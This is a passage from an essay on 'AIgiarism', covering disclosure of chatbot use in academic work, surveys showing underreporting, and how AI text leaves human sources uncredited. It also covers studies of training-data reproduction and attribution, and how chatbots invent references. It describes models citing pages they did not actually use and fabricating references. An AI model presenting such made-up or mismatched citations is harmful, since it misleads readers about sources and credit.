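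On this view, bypass plagiarism, such as copying a textbook's account of Kant while citing only Kant, is worse, though most academics would rank the two the other way round because the bypass plagiarist at least credits the original author. Suppose the textbook misreports Kant and an article copies it in this way. The reader sees a citation that appears to confirm the article's account, and cannot tell that the account came from a textbook. If others copy the article in turn, the mistake gains more citations each time and begins to look well established.

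Taylor may be too lenient about replication. Citations help readers find the original data and see when two reports describe the same experiment. A reviewer who finds the biologist's uncredited account alongside the original could take them for two independent results and become too confident in the finding. That would be a wrong on Taylor's own principle. The principle also fits researchers better than students. The only reader of a first-year essay on the causes of the First World War may be a lecturer who already knows the subject, so a copied essay does not hold back historical knowledge. One could count the student's understanding among the aims of academic work, but that brings back the difficulty about openly using a chatbot.

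Tang applies Taylor's view to researchers who use chatbots. Tang concedes that if plagiarism wronged only the plagiarised author, it would seem impossible to plagiarise a machine, which can't be wronged, and a simple disclosure would settle the matter. The instrumental view avoids this conclusion. For example, a researcher asks ChatGPT for a literature review, and it produces a paragraph about what a study found. The researcher publishes the paragraph and cites the study, but neither reads the study nor mentions ChatGPT. The chatbot takes the place of the textbook in the Kant example. Because chatbots were known to invent and distort material, and could repeat biases in their training text, Tang calls this a "particularly reckless form of bypass plagiarism". Tang sees the main wrong as the potential spread of errors and biases through the literature, and also fears a cycle in which AI writes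 papers that other AI systems review and read.

The comparison with bypass plagiarism works well for literature reviews but does not cover all AIgiarism. Someone who asks a chatbot for a new argument about free will and publishes it without citations has not bypassed any cited source. The same is true of computer code and many student essays.

Even when the text turns out to be accurate, Tang can argue that publishing it unchecked was reckless, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely still did wrong. That is convincing for a researcher who never checked the text, but it does not apply to one who opened every cited study, corrected every misreading and then signed the review without disclosing that a chatbot wrote it.

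Mathematics provides an even cleaner test, because a computer can verify a proof once someone has translated it into a suitable formal language. The *Leiden Declaration* warns that mistakes can enter in the translation between the formal and human versions. Suppose experts have checked the translation too, and a mathematician publishes an AI's verified proof as their own. No error spreads, and there is one more theorem than before. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász argues that mathematicians' main aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both. By that standard the mathematician has done something useful, but they have still lied about whose proof it is and may get a job because of it.

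Taylor could say that the lie impedes knowledge indirectly. It hides from other mathematicians which methods produce results, and if universities appoint people for proofs they did not find, research will eventually suffer. This is a reasonable extension of the view, and it does make the lie wrong even when the text is accurate. But the harm then comes from deceiving people about who did the work rather than from errors in the text.

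Tang's account also has trouble explaining why disclosure matters. A false sentence about a clinical trial is just as false when the writer discloses that ChatGPT wrote it. Tang can reply at most that disclosure warns readers to check, which is true and important, though some of them will not. Errors therefore seem to make AIgiarism worse, but they do not seem to be the reason it is wrong. As models improve, there may be fewer errors to spread, but the deception of examiners could become more serious, because a weak student's mark is more misleading when the chatbot writes excellent essays than when it writes poor ones.

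### Whether plagiarism rules are worth defending

In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* (2025), the Stanford law professors Mark Lemley and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette argue that people who use AI to write rarely infringe copyright but often pass off someone else's work as their own, whether or not they know it. They think rules about credit have a good purpose, and in academic work they regard proper credit as an "essential part of the ecosystem", but they think courts should not enforce these rules.

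Lemley and Ouellette want regulators and universities to separate harms that people tend to combine when arguing about AI. Copyright protects the economic incentive to create new works. Rules against plagiarism protect honesty about where the material in a work came from. Norms of good scholarship require writers to verify their claims and know the relevant literature. A researcher who publishes an unchecked chatbot summary may violate these norms even if the summary copies nobody's work. Lemley and Ouellette write that a paper whose thesis and text came largely from AI "isn't even always a plagiarism problem", though it may be a problem of academic integrity.

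They oppose extending copyright to catch AI-assisted plagiarism, even though unattributed copying "feels instinctively wrong". A university can fail a plagiarised essay without a copyright claim, and intellectual property law is not meant to punish everyone who benefits from another's work. Its limits exist for good reasons, including leaving room for later authors to build on earlier ones.

Frye, who teaches law at the University of Kentucky, agrees with them about the law but disagrees about almost everything else. Frye treats plagiarism rules as a form of privately enforced property, which scholars use to restrict the use of ideas that copyright leaves free. On this view, plagiarism rules, like other property rules, must be justified by their results, and Frye finds no good evidence that they are.

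The usual economic justification for plagiarism norms is that scholars write more when they expect credit. Frye doubts that the prospect of citation makes much difference, because most scholarship is never cited and scholars have stronger reasons to write. They need publications to get jobs, tenure, promotion and research funding. Lemley and Ouellette object that Frye has no evidence that the norms fail to increase scholarship. Frye admits this but argues that defenders of the norms bear the burden of proof, and that if the norms worked, there should be evidence after some 2,000 years. Frye also suspects that the norms favour established scholars over newcomers.

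The moral case against plagiarism is that authors deserve credit and readers deserve to know whom to credit. Frye considers this a belief people accept on faith. In *Plagiarism Is Fine*, published in Techdirt, Frye rejects the idea that plagiarism defrauds readers, arguing that they either don't care or care only because others have browbeaten them into it. Frye would let writers decide when attribution is helpful or deserved.

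AI strengthens Frye's case in one respect. Lemley and Ouellette want writers to make a good-faith effort to find the sources behind an AI's ideas. Frye calls this unworkable, because almost everything has been said before, and pointless, because any reader could run the same search. Frye suggests that perhaps everyone should assume any idea a model produces is conventional wisdom that belongs to nobody. This is plausible for a paragraph on the general causes of inflation, but much less so for an unusual argument from a single economist's article.

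Frye's position is harder to defend when applied to students. Frye argues that a student who copies well has learned a useful skill and one who copies badly will get a bad grade, so no further punishment is necessary. This has some truth for a student who finds, selects and combines passages from a library, but very little for one who types the essay question into a chatbot. The quality of the result then depends mostly on the chatbot, so the grade no longer measures even the student's skill at copying.

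Frye's argument about researchers has a similar weakness. According to Frye, scholars publish mainly to get jobs, tenure, promotion and research funding. The committees that award these treat a publication as evidence of what the person named on it can do, so someone appointed for work a machine did has misled the committee about their abilities. This is true even if the committee doesn't care whether every earlier author received a citation, and even if Frye is right that nobody has shown that the citations' benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

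## What disclosure must say and what it puts right

A student who discloses a chatbot's part in an essay does not commit AIgiarism, but people use "disclosing" and "citing" AI loosely for several acts. A writer can cite a chatbot's output as a source, acknowledge the chatbot as a tool, or hand over the prompts and output for inspection. Each gives the reader different information, so a writer who has done one may still need to do another.

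### Citing, acknowledging and handing over the record

Suppose a city planning student asks ChatGPT why drivers oppose congestion charges and quotes a sentence of the answer in an essay. The student then has ChatGPT write the closing paragraph and edits it lightly.

The quotation needs a citation. In APA style, the American Psychological Association's system, the student writes "(OpenAI, 2025)" after it and adds an entry to the reference list. KPU's *APA Citation*, a Canadian university library's guide, gives the format:

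> OpenAI. (2025, November 3). *Opposition to congestion charges* [Generative AI chat]. ChatGPT.

A link to the chat follows. APA credits the company because it regards a chat as the output of an algorithm, not as personal communication, according to UBC Library's *Generative AI and ChatGPT*. The Modern Language Association's MLA style, common in the humanities, gives no author and starts with the prompt. Under the August 2025 guidance in St. Charles Community College's *Citation Guides*, the entry would be:

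> "Why do drivers oppose congestion charges?" prompt. *ChatGPT*, model GPT-5, OpenAI, 3 Nov. 2025.

Again, a link comes last.

MLA and APA also call for a citation for the closing paragraph, since ChatGPT supplied its content. But readers usually take a citation to mean that the writer got the information from the source and wrote the sentences, so the marker could still credit the student with ChatGPT's prose. An acknowledgement prevents this: "I used ChatGPT to draft the closing paragraph, which I then edited." University of Valley Forge's *MLA Format Style Guide* says that MLA calls for an acknowledgement even when the tool contributed no content, as when it edits or translates the writer's own prose. For such uses, APA has the writer cite ChatGPT in general instead of a particular chat, and explain what it did.

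A student could hand over the record by attaching an appendix with every prompt and reply. Neither style requires this in coursework. Augusta University's *APA 7th Citation Guide* explains that APA recommends keeping prompts and allows writers to add an appendix. Montana Tech reminds instructors that they can require full transcripts even where a style does not. APA's own journals require authors to upload the AI's full output as supplemental material, according to McMaster University. Citing a chat now often hands over much of the record anyway. Montana Tech notes that most chatbots gained a share button in 2025, and the link it creates opens the transcript.

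Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors describe in both the cover letter and the manuscript how they used AI, and failing to do so may count as misconduct. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, ICMJE also asks them to name the tool and say why they used it. Authors are not allowed to cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

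Uppsala University's *Cite using APA* advises students similarly, because chatbot text is unreliable and readers cannot reproduce it. A shared link shows readers what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether it is true. If the essay were about how chatbots describe public opinion, the student would be right to cite the chat. For a claim about drivers, the student should find a survey of drivers.

APA's rules also have a gap. Writers don't have to cite AI built into common software, such as Copilot in Microsoft Word, which UBC Library says APA sees as similar to a spellchecker. But Copilot can draft a closing paragraph just as ChatGPT can, so a student could follow this rule and still commit AIgiarism.

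The statement "AI was used in preparing this essay" tells a marker little, since the AI could have corrected the punctuation or written the whole argument. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) give a more useful disclosure in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*. They name the version of GPT and explain that they used it in April and May 2025 to help write code for the analysis and figures, and that human experts checked the output. A student should also identify the passages where AI was used, because a marker has to decide which passages to give credit for.

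Where the statement goes matters less, as long as the reader will see it. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials* places disclosure of AI help with text in the acknowledgements or a footnote, and of help with data in the methods section. Conventions still vary between fields and regions. STM's *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* gives this variation as the reason publishers, the Committee on Publication Ethics and two international science bodies began drafting a common standard.

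### What a statement puts right

An accurate disclosure corrects the reader's belief about who wrote the text. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, separate two wrongs in plagiarism: the writer gains credit they did not earn, and someone else loses credit they deserved. Disclosure can remedy the first, but not the second if ChatGPT's paragraph reproduces a scholar's idea and neither the student nor the model can name the scholar. Earp and colleagues' sample statement is honest in warning readers that the model's training data may have included similar published work, but it does not give anyone credit.

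A disclosure statement also doesn't show that the student can do the task. A marker who knows that ChatGPT drafted the closing paragraph can leave it out of the mark, but still doesn't know whether the student could have written one. If the essay is meant to test that ability, the marker needs other evidence, such as a conversation about the argument or a paragraph the student writes under supervision.

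Disclosure also leaves the facts in the paragraph unchecked. ICMJE treats checking as a separate duty and tells authors to review AI output carefully because it can be wrong, incomplete or biased. Roy Perlis, a JAMA editor, told MedPage Today for *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) that having to disclose ensures authors at least briefly consider that they are responsible for the whole article. This seems right, though an author can briefly consider that responsibility and still check nothing.

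Disclosure does not make a forbidden use acceptable. John Benjamins' *AI policy* lets authors use AI for some purposes without disclosing it, and treats others as unethical even if the author discloses them. JAMA's rules of August 2026, summarised in RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), require specific disclosure in the acknowledgements. Under the same rules, authors may not use AI to generate references and should not use it to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor.

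### Objections to full records

A complete record of prompts and output seems to be the most honest form of disclosure because it would show how much of an argument the student brought to the chat, which a one-sentence statement cannot. Earp and colleagues point out that refining the prompts can be much of the intellectual work in using a model, so someone who attaches only the final ones would understate their own contribution.

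But they also raise objections to attaching everything. One is that a single day's work on a paper can produce hundreds of prompts, which few reviewers would read. Another is privacy, especially when a model has long-term memory and may bring details from unrelated conversations into its replies. A student who has asked the same chatbot about an illness could find traces of it in a transcript meant for a tutor. APA allows for such cases by letting writers cite the tool generally when citing a specific chat would be unethical or unhelpful.

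Their remaining objection is that people work differently when someone is watching. Earp and colleagues compare this to writing while another person stares at your screen. A student might avoid asking an elementary question or trying out a foolish idea if the marker will read it later. The effect is plausible, and it would most affect students who use a chatbot as a tutor, which is one of its better uses.

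Students also choose what to attach and can leave prompts out, as Kim and colleagues' interviewee did. They could also use a second account and attach nothing from it. A full record therefore does more to help honest students prove what they did than to expose dishonest ones. It seems better to require a short statement from everyone and ask students to keep their chats in case a question arises. Knowing that a tutor might ask for the chats would still inhibit some students, but less than knowing that a tutor will read everything.

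### How many people disclose

Few authors declare AI use to medical journals, even when asked directly. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and found that 5.7% disclosed AI use. Earlier studies had put AI use among researchers at between 28% and 76%. Researchers who use AI may not have used it on the particular manuscript they submitted, but that is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

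Perlis and colleagues found an even lower rate at 13 JAMA Network journals. MedPage Today reports that authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted between August 2023 and October 2025, though the share rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over the period. About two-thirds of the declared uses were for correcting or refining language, and only 5.5% were for drafting. Much of the declared use would therefore not have been AIgiarism even if authors had not disclosed it.

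Wolfrath and colleagues compared declared AI use with estimated AI use in the same articles. They ran 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*, published between January 2022 and March 2025, through a commercial AI detector to estimate whether AI had written more than a tenth of each. The detector flagged 195 articles (2.7%), and the monthly share flagged rose from zero to 11.3%. Only six of the 195 (3.1%) disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing.

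That last figure probably makes authors look less honest than they were. Before AI writing tools became popular, the detector already flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a month, and most of those authors presumably had nothing to disclose. The JAMA journals also did not require disclosure until August 2023, about halfway through the period. The detector may also have missed some AI text, since it flagged only six of the fifteen articles that disclosed AI writing help, though the other nine may have used too little AI to reach the threshold. The rise to 11.3% is much harder to attribute to false alarms, and disclosure did not rise nearly as much.

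In mathematics, by contrast, Quanta Magazine reported that about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions by late November 2026, twice the share that Abrishami found among preprints in August. Perhaps mathematicians have less to fear from disclosure, because a reader can check a proof regardless of who found it. Widespread use of AI may also have made it normal to mention it.

Most of the evidence on students comes from surveys. *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but respondents estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The two figures should be close, since the respondents are one another's peers. Ling, Kale and Imas attribute the gap mainly to social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers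 that make oneself look good.

The students could instead have overestimated their peers' use, as KQED notes. In a second survey, the researchers asked undergraduates to explain the gap. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* reports that they mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. This makes under-reporting more plausible, but these undergraduates were still guessing about what other students did.

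A list experiment avoids the problem because it never asks anyone about their peers. Researchers give one group a list of harmless activities and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as cheating with AI. Each person reports only how many of the activities they have done, so nobody admits to any particular one. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.4, about 40% of people have done the sensitive activity. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that students concealed AI cheating when asked about it directly. The data are from 2023, when chatbots were new, but they support the Chicago team's interpretation. Students who hide AI use in a survey have even more reason to hide it from the person marking their work.

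### The cost of disclosing

People who disclose AI use have some reason to expect it to count against them. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments in which participants judged professors, supervisors, analysts and others who either disclosed using AI or did not. Participants consistently trusted people less if they disclosed, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. They trusted people even less, however, when a third party exposed the AI use.

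Trust is separate from a mark or an editor's decision. In the JAMA Network data, authors disclosed AI use more often in manuscripts that journals rejected, or that authors withdrew before review, than in those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. This does not show that editors penalised disclosure, because authors from countries where English is not an official language also disclosed more often, and the manuscripts may have differed in quality.

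Even a small penalty for disclosing AI use encourages students to hide it when concealment is hard to detect. Suppose a tutor allows chatbots, but thinks less of an essay when the student discloses using one and gives it 5 fewer marks. A student who hides the chatbot loses 60 marks if the tutor finds out. A student who cares only about marks will hide it whenever the chance of discovery is below 5 in 60, or about 8%. Most of the students who lose marks for using AI will then be those who disclosed it.

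Some loss of marks is fair, since the student should get no credit for what ChatGPT wrote. *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026), a survey of students of academic English, asks separately whether disclosure might harm their grades and whether it might make instructors evaluate their work more critically. An instructor who reads the AI's paragraphs more critically is doing their job. The penalty becomes unfair when the instructor also gives less credit for paragraphs that the student wrote alone, or treats a declared grammar check as a sign of laziness.

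Journals have tried to reduce concealment by requiring authors to answer a question about AI use, so that anyone hiding it has to lie rather than say nothing. The BMJ journals made such questions compulsory in April 2024, and the 5.7% disclosure rate comes from the seven months that followed. The rate rose from 4.5% to 7.3% during that time, but a compulsory question alone evidently does not make authors candid. The BMJ team suggests that some authors omit AI use deliberately and others are unsure what to declare. A rule that names the uses it covers would help those who are unsure, which is one practical advantage of Resnik and Hosseini's proposal to require disclosure only for substantial use.

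When AI use is banned, people may also keep using it but stop disclosing it. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that very few peer reviewers declared AI use, and the highest rate at any JAMA journal was 0.9%. They suggest that the rates may be low because guidance forbids reviewers from using AI. JAMA's new rules also forbid authors from having AI generate opinion pieces and letters, which used to be the submissions most likely to disclose AI use. An author who does so anyway can't disclose it without admitting to breaking the rules.

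Teachers face the same difficulty. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says students get mixed messages because some faculty threaten harsh consequences for any AI use they detect. A student who has heard this from one lecturer may not believe another who invites openness. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), based on interviews with 19 computing students, describes selective disclosure, in which students tell only some people about their AI use. Kale has responded by allowing more AI in class and giving explicit instructions for using it.

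A tutor can make honesty easier still by promising in advance that students who declare a permitted use of AI will lose only the credit for what the AI did. The promise is easiest to keep if the tutor marks the student's own passages before reading how the rest was produced, which is possible only if the disclosure statement identifies those passages exactly.

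## Human sources that AI text leaves uncredited

A scholar who is stuck on an argument gives ChatGPT a few fragments of it, and ChatGPT returns a clear paragraph. The scholar thinks the paragraph says what they had been trying to say, edits it lightly and puts it in an essay. The paragraph's ideas closely follow an obscure paper that Smith published in 1975. The scholar does not cite the paper because they have never read it and ChatGPT does not mention it.

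Earp and colleagues use this imaginary case to introduce the provenance problem, in which a human author loses credit because AI text contains their ideas and neither the user nor the model can trace those ideas to them. The problem can arise without AIgiarism. Even if the scholar discloses that ChatGPT drafted the paragraph, Smith still gets no credit.

### How Smith's ideas could reach the essay

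How much the scholar is to blame depends on how ChatGPT got the ideas. Suppose the scholar had Smith's paper, or a later paper that cites it, on their own computer, uploaded it to ChatGPT, and never checked the paragraph against it. Earp and colleagues regard this as plain scholarly negligence, in which the AI is almost incidental.

The scholar is less to blame if ChatGPT found the paper by searching the web or a database. ChatGPT had the paper's address when it produced the paragraph and could have displayed it, so its designers are partly at fault. But the scholar could still have asked for sources and opened them.

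If the ideas came from ChatGPT's training, it has no web address to display for them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that even researchers typically can't identify where or how a model stores a particular text. A scholar who has searched the literature in the normal way and missed Smith has done little wrong, though Earp and colleagues allow that the scholar may bear some responsibility for using a tool with this known risk.

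The finished paragraph could look the same in all these cases, so a panel would need the chat and the uploaded files to tell the cases apart. This gives honest writers another reason to keep those records.

### What disclosure cannot give back

Disclosing the use of AI stops the scholar from taking unearned credit, but it doesn't give Smith the credit she is due. Even a full record of the prompts and replies would not lead readers to her paper, because her name doesn't appear in it. In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, Lemley and Ouellette also doubt that disclosure alone will satisfy people whose ideas a model has copied.

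Missing citations also keep readers from finding later work on an argument. Earp and colleagues imagine that García found a subtle error in Smith's argument in 1978 and that Müller repaired it in 1981. A citation to Smith would lead readers to both the objection and the repair. Without it, the scholar may publish the faulty argument, and someone will have to rediscover García's objection.

### Forgetful people and forgetful colleagues

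People also forget where they got an idea and mistake it for their own, which is called cryptomnesia. A historian who read Smith as a student might "invent" her argument twenty years later and, without lying, take credit that belongs to Smith. Unlike the historian, who might recognise Smith's paper on seeing it again, a scholar who got the argument from ChatGPT never knew its source.

Advice from a colleague is a closer comparison. Suppose a senior colleague read Smith decades ago, has forgotten doing so, and suggests her argument to the scholar. The scholar thanks the colleague in the acknowledgements but does not credit Smith, just as the scholar did not credit her when thanking ChatGPT.

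Earp and colleagues see two differences between a forgetful colleague and a chatbot. The colleague advises a few people, while a chatbot can pass on unsourced ideas to anyone who asks. The colleague can also take some of the blame, which a language model cannot. Earp and colleagues therefore place the chatbot's case in what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap, where harm occurs but no one is obviously to blame. This may excuse the developers too easily, since they chose the training texts and released a system that could not name its sources, though Earp and colleagues do ask whether developers have a duty to improve attribution.

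Human scholars set a low standard for comparison. Martin cites research from the 1980s that found scientific papers cite only a small fraction of their influences. But much of what goes uncited is background knowledge, and omitting that is less serious than omitting the one paper whose argument the essay reproduces.

### Whether the resemblance is a coincidence

ChatGPT might have produced the same paragraph even if Smith had never written her paper. In that case, the scholar would owe her only a citation after learning of the paper, as any researcher would owe someone who had the same idea first.

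Earp and colleagues contrast Smith's obscure paper with two better-known sources. The Bible appears so often in training text that a model can easily reproduce it word for word. A paper by Jones (2005) is well known in a small field, so if a model's output reflects Jones's main ideas, Jones probably influenced it. The link to Smith's paper is much weaker. As a result, little-known authors, who may need credit most, have the most trouble showing that they deserve it.

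Researchers can estimate experimentally how often such coincidences happen. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to write news articles about events from before and after the end of their training data. They looked for runs of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that the models had retained reports of them. It was still substantial for the later events, where a model could match only stock phrases and older articles.

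*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for ideas. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025, and the study compared these with papers that researchers published in 2026. Two of the models were too old to have seen the 2026 papers, but their proposals still matched some of the ideas in those papers, and more often than the newer models' proposals did. Models can therefore arrive at the same ideas as papers they have never seen, probably because they and the human authors start from the same earlier work.

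Most of these matches concerned the problem or the motivation, while concrete methods and research plans matched much less often. Coincidence is therefore a good explanation if ChatGPT's paragraph shares only Smith's question, but a poor one if the paragraph also has her unusual example and every step of her argument in the same order. Even then, the model may have learned the argument from a later author who discussed Smith.

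### Whether the model is a plagiarist

Martin proposes treating the language model itself as a plagiarist, because its output presents other people's ideas without acknowledgement. He calls this "automated plagiarism" and draws on actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats technologies as actors alongside people. On this view, a student who submits a chatbot's essay plagiarises from a plagiariser, like a politician reading out a speech that the speechwriter copied from someone else.

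One reply, which Martin himself considers reasonable, is that a model has neither consciousness nor purpose and so can only mimic a plagiarist. Lack of intent does not rule out plagiarism, because people can plagiarise by accident. But plagiarism, at least as Helgesson and Eriksson define it, also involves implying that the work is one's own, and a chatbot's explanation of an argument does not usually imply that the chatbot thought of it. That implication normally arises when a person signs the text.

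The mathematician Elchanan Mossel uses the same term slightly differently. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) defines automated plagiarism as misattribution that results from how models generate text, whatever the researcher intended. Mossel describes how this can happen without anyone lying. A researcher asks a chatbot whether a result is new, the chatbot replies that its search did not find the result, and the researcher announces a discovery. Mossel's use of the term seems better because it describes a process that researchers can interrupt and does not require a model to be guilty of anything. Martin's use has the advantage of drawing attention to the authors whose work the models use, whom a university may overlook if it focuses only on the student.

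Mossel argues that outsiders cannot tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or retrieved it without credit unless they can search its training data. Even a search could miss a result that appears there in another formulation or language. This is true of many routine results, but not of all results. Claude's improved bound on the zeros of the zeta function cannot be a copy of a published theorem, because no published theorem was as strong. Individual steps in such a proof could still have uncredited human sources.

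### How much language models copy

Martin relies on a study of copying by Lee, Le and colleagues (2022), *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, which tested GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers compared batches of 10,000 machine-written texts with a recreation of GPT-2's training data. Depending on how the model selected each word, 47 to 70 texts per batch copied a passage exactly, 16 to 32 paraphrased one, and 5 to 38 reused a passage's ideas in a longer or shorter form.

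The balance changed when Lee and colleagues trained a version further on scientific articles about COVID-19. In one batch, 548 texts paraphrased those articles, while only 46 copied them word for word. A search for exact copies would have missed most of the borrowing.

Lee and colleagues present their figures as lower bounds, since their software missed more than half of the reused ideas in tests. It may also have counted some coincidental matches as reuse. One of their examples of paraphrase is a sentence saying that heart disease, diabetes and hypertension make COVID-19 more dangerous, which many of the articles presumably reported. The matching article cited earlier studies for the point, and those studies deserved more of the credit.

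Later studies of exact copying give very different figures depending on the length of the passages they count. Aerni and colleagues found that 7% to 15% of the text in chatbots' answers belonged to passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. The median for people doing comparable writing tasks was zero. But 50 characters is only about eight words, and many of the matches were common phrases.

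Language models rarely copy long passages of their training data in ordinary use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked three open models against their complete training data and counted outputs of at least 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) that appeared in full in a training document. They found at most 3 per 10,000 outputs when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, and between 14 and 52 when it was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did from such openings, but most of it was software licences, code and templates.

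Models can retain far more text than they normally reproduce. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering nearly all of a few books from one commercial model, although most attempts recovered little.

Smith's case concerns ideas, which are harder to count. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents, all on AI research, comprised 36 new proposals and 14 proposals and papers that earlier studies had presented as examples of what AI could do. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that corresponded part by part to one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant much of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who had written the supposed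 sources whether they agreed.

The authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% with the cases where no author could be reached. One of the confirmed proposals had the same method as a 2023 paper on measuring a model's uncertainty, but renamed its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Reviewers in an earlier study had not noticed the match, presumably because they were judging novelty and had no reason to suspect copying. Turnitin, the text-matching service that many universities use, did not identify the source of any confirmed case.

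These percentages are hard to interpret because the experts did not search human proposals for sources in the same way, and some of those might also have scored 4 or 5. People told to expect plagiarism may also exaggerate it, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. The result also does not show that the models retained the methods from training, because the system that wrote the new proposals first searched for related papers and could have taken a method from one of them. The proposals date from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rate for current models could be quite different.

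### Tracing output to its training data

If developers could trace a paragraph to the texts that shaped it, ChatGPT could name Smith. The most direct method is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The tool uses an index sorted in advance, like a dictionary, and searches 3.2 billion documents in about four and a half seconds.

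The tool finds documents that match the output's wording, but they may not be its source. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction. Anyone who cited that piece would probably have credited the wrong person. Liu and colleagues themselves warn users not to treat the documents it finds as causes of the output or as citations for it.

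Rewording also defeats an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and for longer passages the true source no longer ranked first. Smith's argument would be at least as hard to find after ChatGPT had reworded it.

Other methods look for similar meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one that retrieves the training passages most like a given output. The paper acknowledges that the scores do not come from the model's own computation, so the method might find Smith's paper but could not show that it affected the output. *DataDignity* (2026) tests methods of this kind by training models on a known collection of documents and checking whether the methods can identify which one supports an answer. The collection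 includes decoys on the same topic with the crucial facts removed, so that a method cannot succeed just by finding a similar document.

Researchers have to examine the model to measure influence itself. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust a model slightly to make a piece of its output more likely, and then adjust it to make that output less likely. They record which training texts the model becomes better or worse at predicting, and assume that the most affected texts had the most influence. Their method outperformed earlier ones, but they call finding the most influential training data a "fundamental open problem". All these methods require access to the training data, which the major commercial developers do not publish.

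### What search with citations changes

A chatbot that searches the web can link to the pages it retrieved, which should reduce the provenance problem, though how much depends partly on the product. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 14,000 answers from chatbots with web search in spring 2025. Perplexity's chatbots visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited five. Google's gave no clickable source in 92% of answers. These products have since changed, but the differences suggest that companies can improve attribution by redesigning their search tools.

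A model with search can also answer from memory and then add a citation. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by changing a fact, such as a date, in the pages they gave to a model. If the model still gave the true date, it must have drawn it from memory. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims tested came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to at least 89% of these claims. With unaltered pages, a reader who followed such a citation could find the right date there and would have no reason to suspect that the model had got it elsewhere.

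Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how superficial a model's choice of citation can be. A model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. In three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model switched its citation to an altered page for 9% to 15% of its cited sentences.

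A chatbot may cite the page it used and still miss the person who deserves credit. If a 2015 review restates Smith's argument without naming her, a chatbot that finds the review will cite the review. If the review does name her, the chatbot may copy the reference without retrieving her paper, which Martin would call secondary-source plagiarism. The review's author would then get no credit for having found Smith's paper.

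Search is more useful to a scholar who suspects that an idea came from someone else. Earp and colleagues suggest treating AI text as a draft and checking the literature for similar work before publishing it. Gupta and Pruthi tested how well AI can help with this by having a model disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. Two language models each recognised the copying about 89% of the time when they were given a proposal and its source, but they succeeded in only 51% and 69% of cases when they had to find the source through an academic search engine. A search may therefore lead the scholar to Smith, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the idea is new.

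## Errors and invented references in AI text

ChatGPT can repeat a scholar's argument without naming her, and it can also credit her with a paper she never wrote. An invented reference has authors, a title, a journal and page numbers, and looks just like the genuine references around it.

### How a model produces a reference to nothing

Without access to a search tool or database, a language model cannot look up a reference. It generates one as it generates all text, one likely fragment at a time. Its training text contained millions of references, so the format is nearly always right. The content is reliable only if that particular reference appeared so often in the training text that the correct continuation is much more likely than any other.

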